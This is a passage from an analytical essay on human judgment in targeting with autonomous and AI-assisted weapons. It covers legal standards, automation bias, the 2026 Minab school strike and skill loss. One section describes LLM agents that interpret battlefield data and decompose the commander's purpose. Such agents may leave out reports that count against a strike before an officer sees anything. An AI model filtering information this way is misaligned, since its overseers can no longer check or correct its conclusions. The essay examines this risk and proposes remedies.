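| US directive (2023) | Training in what the system can and cannot do | Through training only | No requirement | Attacks must match what the commander and operator intended |
| Kelly's bill (2026) | Understanding of the setting in which the weapon operates | Regular tests of identifying targets and threats by hand | Records that allow a review after an attack | Reports of attacks that didn't match the commander's intent |
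| ICRC position (2021) | Ability to predict and explain the weapon's effects | No requirement | Supervision, with time to intervene | No requirement |
| Proportionality rule | Reasonable use of the information available | Implied if the standard is a commander's | Comparing harm and advantage, and stopping if the facts change | The attacker's aim determines what counts as an advantage |

All four require knowledge, and the American texts also give intent a large role. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" by what commanders and operators meant to attack. This tests whether the weapon did what people wanted, not whether they should have wanted it, so a commander with a bad purpose and an accurate weapon would pass the test.

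Experience gets much less attention. The directive relies on training to provide it, but Kahneman and Klein would ask whether operators had practised on realistic cases and learned quickly when they were wrong. Kelly's bill comes closer to meeting those conditions, because operators who regularly have to identify targets by hand will keep some trained recognition. Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, also proposed a study of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills", which the Senate committee added to its bill. The study would be a first step towards finding out whether officers lose judgment when software does the tasks that would have given them practice.

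The American texts neglect reflection more than any other part of judgment. An operator with a clear interface and a valid training certificate could meet every requirement in the directive without ever reconsidering a first impression. Kelly's bill would preserve the weapon's decision logic and the operator's actions for later review, but not the operator's reasons. A reviewer could see that an operator approved a strike after four seconds, but would have to ask the operator why.

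## When should a human keep the decision?

An operator who approves a strike after four seconds may satisfy a rule that requires human judgment, but it isn't obvious who benefits. There are two good reasons to want a human to decide. A human may get better results than a machine, and somebody has to be responsible for what happens.

### Results and responsibility

The argument that people should decide because they get better results holds only as long as they do. Software already diagnoses difficult cases more accurately than general doctors, and it may soon be better than most soldiers at telling a rifle from a broom handle. If results were all that mattered, an army should hand over each task as soon as a machine could do it better.

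The argument from responsibility does not depend on what machines can do. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first American directive on autonomous weapons, makes this argument in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), an article for the ICRC's law and policy blog. He asks which decisions, if we had all the technology in the world, would still need human judgment, "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't".

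Scharre starts from the law of war, whose rules bind people. A weapon has no legal duties, so nobody can pass a duty on to it. The US military's law of war manual allows that a weapon may make factual determinations, such as whether to fire, but it leaves compliance with the law to people. Scharre concludes that every attack needs at least three things:

1. A human judges whether the attack is lawful.
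2. That human knows enough about the targets, the weapon and the surroundings to make the judgment.
3. The weapon operates within limits of time, space, targets and means, so that the judgment still holds when it strikes.

One attack can include many separate strikes, so on this view nobody has to approve each target. But an attack cannot go on for months.

States wrote these rules and could change them, but changing the law would not enable software to answer for a death. Investigators can replace a faulty program but can't punish it. Wood and Rebera hold that a machine can take over the tasks in a person's role but never the responsibility. After a wrongful strike, somebody has to explain the decision and perhaps face a court.

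Responsibility alone would be a poor reason to accept more deaths, since families would rather have a living child than an officer to blame. A contributor to the ICRC (2018) blog asks whether the law is meant to give victims the "best protections possible" or the "best protections humanly possible". The first reading implies that an army with a more accurate machine ought to use it, while the second accepts some human error. An officer can responsibly choose the more accurate machine, so responsibility and accuracy conflict only if responsibility requires a human to pick each target, which Scharre denies.

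### The case against the human soldier

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks people are bad at upholding the law of war. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he objects that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are often tired, frightened or angry.

Heller describes a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers assessed incoming aircraft in a realistic ship simulation, across six 18-minute scenarios. They ignored how common hostile aircraft were and how reliable their sources were, and they remembered evidence better when it supported their conclusions. Experienced officers made the same errors as trainees. Kahneman and Klein's conditions would predict this, since naval officers meet very few real attackers and so get little feedback.

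CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, found that misidentification was a leading cause of mistaken attacks. Heller cites one estimate that it caused half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Compassion cannot prevent these deaths, because the soldier doesn't expect to kill a civilian.

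Soldiers also kill civilians on purpose. Heller cites a list of 20 conflicts in which armed groups were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. Machines don't panic or seek revenge, and some roboticists think engineers could build in the basic laws of war so that no single commander could override them. A contributor to the ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025) replies that emotions are indispensable to moral reasoning. Both may be right, because people who can feel for an enemy can also hate one. But the killings in Heller's list weigh against the human soldier.

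Heller's last argument is about speed. He expects fights between machines to become too fast for people to follow, and thinks nobody will be able to supervise a swarm of drones. He therefore prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Under this approach, people choose a lawful type of target before the battle, when they are rested and have time to argue, and establish that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

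In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply that Heller compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. One of his accuracy figures came from a company's own material, and another from a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. They also think the technology changes what the remaining humans do. They cite reporting on Project Maven, an American military AI programme, in which an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

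Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that companies exaggerate. He would let an army use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of fight only if the army proves that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but thinks that meeting it in close combat in crowded cities may take decades or never happen.

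This is a fair test of the argument from results, and Schwarz and Renic don't offer a better one. It is hard to apply, because it needs error rates for soldiers and machines in the same conditions, and armies publish very little that outsiders could check. Heller is also too confident that the law mostly depends on visible signs, such as uniforms and raised hands. No visible sign shows whether a wounded man crawling towards a rifle can still defend himself.

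### What a person needs in order to judge

If an army does keep a human in charge, that person has to be able to judge. Four of the things they need follow from the five parts of judgment:

1. Information about this target and its surroundings, recent enough to trust and including anything that counts against the attack. General knowledge is no use without it.
2. Relevant experience, meaning practice on similar cases with feedback. Trained instinct comes from the same practice.
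3. Time to reflect, so that they can question a first impression and ask for what is missing.
4. A purpose of their own that the attack might fail to serve, such as winning the fight without killing the neighbours. Someone whose only aim is to clear the queue before the end of a shift has no reason to stop.
5. Authority to refuse.

The last one comes from the difference between a judgment and a decision, since an officer may conclude that a strike is wrong and still be unable to stop it. Formal authority to stop it may not be enough. If approving takes one click and refusing means writing an explanation for a colonel, a tired officer will be tempted to approve.

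Other lists overlap with this one. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Kate Devitt quotes in *Meaningful Human Command*, asks for time to deliberate, training, information and accountability. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, asks for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack. Neither list includes the person's purpose, but an officer with perfect information and plenty of time to deliberate might still not care who is in the target building.

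When one of the five is missing and nobody can supply it, an army can either make the judgment earlier, while all five are present, or hold fire.

### A ship under missile attack

Ships' automatic defences are the strongest case for leaving the last step to a machine. A missile that skims the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the earth until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see it is roughly 4.1 × (√*r* + √*m*), where *r* is the height of the radar and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres:

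1. √20 + √5 ≈ 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7
2. 4.1 × 6.7 ≈ 27 kilometres

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 27 kilometres in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres per second covers it in about 30. If four of the faster missiles arrive together, a sailor who has to approve each shot has less than eight seconds per missile, and the defence needs some of that time to work.

People do badly under this kind of pressure, whether or not they trust the machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed it was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing. Heller cites this as a case of people trusting a machine too little. In 2003 the software of an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile. The crew trusted the software too much and shot down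 the jet, killing both airmen.

The captain has far more time before the ship comes within range. They can check which airliners will cross the area and how fast and low an object must fly before the system treats it as a missile. They can also decide which directions to exclude and when to switch the system to automatic and back. Nearly all the useful judgment is in these choices.

Devitt proposes a formal version of this, an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first watch the system in simulation, slowed down until they could follow each step, and then write down what it may do. The comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, while a captain accepts them on behalf of airline passengers. Patients also often fail to foresee their illness, so a directive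 should expire when circumstances change.

### A strike on an occupied building

The enemy headquarters on the ground floor of an apartment block will still be there tomorrow, so speed is a much weaker reason for handing the decision to an autonomous system. If the target is a leader who may leave within the hour, the commander has to weigh the chance that the leader escapes against the lives of the people upstairs, which also requires judgment.

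| What the person needs | Sailor as missiles approach | Captain some hours earlier | Officer considering the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A track on a screen | Flight schedules and test results | Recent pictures and reports, if somebody collects them |
| Relevant experience | Exercises | Exercises with this system | Past strikes, if the officer learned who died |
| Time to reflect | Seconds | Hours | Hours or days, unless a superior sets a deadline |
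| Purpose | Saving the ship | Saving the ship without hitting an airliner | Gaining an advantage that is worth the harm |
| Authority to refuse | Exists, but with hardly any time to use it | Can leave automatic mode off | Can reject the strike, if superiors tolerate it |

Planners can make part of this judgment in advance, for example by forbidding strikes on any building without pictures from the past day. They can't make all of it, because who is inside can change. A building that is empty at midnight may hold two hundred children at ten in the morning. So a human should keep the decision here until shortly before the strike, and be able to cancel it. Software can help by comparing old and new pictures or estimating how many people are inside.

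Both cases also depend on what the weapon attacks. An incoming missile has nobody aboard, so a false alarm wastes only ammunition if the captain has properly excluded aircraft, whereas a false alarm about an apartment block kills the residents.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised by the Hindi news site Jagran. ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?* (2026), an Iranian agency's account of a Newsweek article, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children.

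The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017, walls and a separate gate divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed bright walls and a football pitch. Some American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) also traces the strike to a record that nobody had adequately updated.

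People dispute how much AI had to do with the strike. Officials told Bloomberg that the rush to attack had left little time to check targets, that the Pentagon had cut the teams that protect civilians, and that some staff relied too heavily on the AI in Palantir's Maven Smart System. But in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials and others blame the people who compile target lists. They say the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that this target came from a list analysts had built up over decades. A search of the internet would have found the school.

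Outlook India reported in September 2026, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November.

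Without those findings, outsiders cannot say how to divide the blame. But the two accounts agree that the record was wrong, and that alone shows how little a human's final approval may add. An experienced, well-intentioned officer with an hour to think would still have seen a barracks in the file. The analysts who got it right in 2019 had no influence on the decision.

Minab is also a difficult case for Heller, who expects people to judge better in the calmer period before a battle. A judgment made then can be out of date by the time somebody acts on it. Analysts chose the Minab target in advance, from a list that military lawyers could review, and it was still wrong.

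The speed of the strikes made things worse. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a team needs half an hour to review each target again, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which about 21 teams working around the clock could finish in a day. The Pentagon could have found those people or struck fewer targets on the first day. The war was still going on nine months later, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

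### How people check a machine's answers

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experiments on automation bias, or uncritical trust in a machine, support their concern.

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that signalled when to respond and was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it and the students had been told the gauges were always correct.

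The students were not experts and had little at stake, but professionals do something similar. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience were correct about 80 per cent of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to about 20 per cent among the least experienced and about 46 per cent among the most experienced.

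A little knowledge about AI may increase the risk that people rely on it too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from a human or an AI. People with no background in AI were slightly wary of it, those with a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore make an army's operators worse at checking the system's output.

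Heller cites reviews finding that warnings don't prevent automation bias and that more accurate machines can make it worse. Suppose a system is wrong about one target in 20. An operator who approves 80 an hour will see about four wrong ones. After a week, most people will stop checking. So the argument from results gets weaker as machines improve, partly because the human becomes less likely to catch the errors that remain.

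### When an AI agent has already done the interpreting

Davidovic's argument applies even to an officer with no automation bias. It concerns armies' use of AI agents built on large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to combine battlefield data. Older software asks for human input at points engineers fixed beforehand, whereas an agent decides for itself when it has enough data, sends another drone if it doesn't, and works out what conflicting reports mean. If a drone shows four vehicles, a patrol reports a small convoy, and an intercepted message requests fuel for more trucks than that, the agent may conclude that the mismatch itself matters. It also remembers earlier cases and changes how it treats new ones.

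Davidovic proposes a minimum standard for human judgment, which is that it must form part of the explanation of what happened. The argument then goes:

1. Which target an army strikes depends mainly on the purpose of the mission and on the data that identify the target.
2. An agent that combines the data also breaks the commander's purpose into smaller goals.
3. So the agent has processed both of the things that explain the strike before the officer sees anything.

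Davidovic compares the officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone like the suspect was near the scene and owned the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers, but charges an innocent person because the police officer left out the video.

Critics could point to the people who test the agent before use, or to those who monitor it. Davidovic replies that testers are too far from any particular strike, and that no human could follow the agent's work in real time without another AI to interpret it.

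A harder objection is that commanders have always relied on intelligence staff to choose which reports reach them, and nobody concludes that generals never exercise judgment. Davidovic can answer that human judgment still explains the outcome in those cases, even if it was the analyst's and not the general's. This is a good answer if the concern is responsibility, because an investigator can question the analyst. It doesn't address results, because an agent that left out fewer alibis than human analysts do would better protect the people on the ground.

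The comparison also suggests a partial remedy. Many courts require prosecutors to hand over evidence that helps the accused. An army could similarly require an agent to list the reports it discounted, and give officers time to read them. This would give officers some of the missing information, though a list of 3,000 reports would be too long to be useful.

Davidovic thinks a ban would be unrealistic, given how quickly armies are adopting these tools, and wants governments to stop treating a human signature as the main safeguard. They should test the systems harder, build in limits that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and decide how far from the outcome a human judgment can be and still count. This is good advice, particularly about the signature, because officials who believe that a person at the end will catch mistakes may do less to prevent them.

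### Spending judgment where it matters

Keeping more decisions with people has a drawback, because nobody can judge well all day. Wood and Rebera treat a person's judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. A veteran uses less of it on a routine decision than a novice does.

They imagine a commander whose neighbour is massing forces but has not attacked. The commander can handle the present threats, but not a second front or sabotage in the rear as well, and nobody else has capacity to spare. The commander could let software analyse surveillance reports, or let it launch interceptors when fixed conditions are met. A third option is to let it run the whole process of finding and attacking targets, but only for incoming missiles and drones, and to keep control of everything else.

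Wood and Rebera's rule is to hand over a task to an opaque system only when a person's judgment would otherwise run out before the necessary decisions are made. They picture a meter that runs from 100 down to 0, and think someone who delegated correctly should end the day near 0. That seems wrong for soldiers, because a commander should keep some judgment in reserve in case the enemy attacks at midnight. Nobody can measure how much judgment a person has left, either. Tired people often misjudge how tired they are, and psychologists who tried in 2016 to repeat a standard experiment on mental depletion, with more than 2,000 participants in 23 laboratories, found almost no effect. Lack of sleep does harm decisions, but a single store of judgment is only a metaphor.

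A commander who approves every interceptor will have less attention left for the decision about the apartment block. Launching interceptors is the safest decision to hand over and the apartment block is the most dangerous, so requiring a human for both could worsen the more important judgment.

### Do people lose the skill?

Someone who hands over a task stops practising it and may lose the skill needed to take it back. Wood and Rebera answer that their rule makes delegation an exception, so people keep deciding most things themselves. But they admit that a commander might always hand over the same task first, and that they have no sure way to prevent the loss of that skill.

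The best evidence on how automation affects skills comes from outside the military. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where the plane was without a map display, working out the next step and noticing that an instrument had failed. If the same holds for officers, they will lose the ability to assess a situation before the ability to operate equipment.

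Doctors may be affected faster. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations. When they worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent a few months afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. Such a quick decline among experienced doctors is still a warning.

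Neither study involved soldiers, and people who judge targets get so little feedback that they may have less skill to lose. But the pilots and doctors had learned their work before the software arrived. A lieutenant who starts a career approving a machine's suggestions may never gain the experience needed to judge them. If armies want to be able to return a decision to people, they will have to keep some officers practising it without the machine, on exercises with known answers, even after the machine has become better at it.
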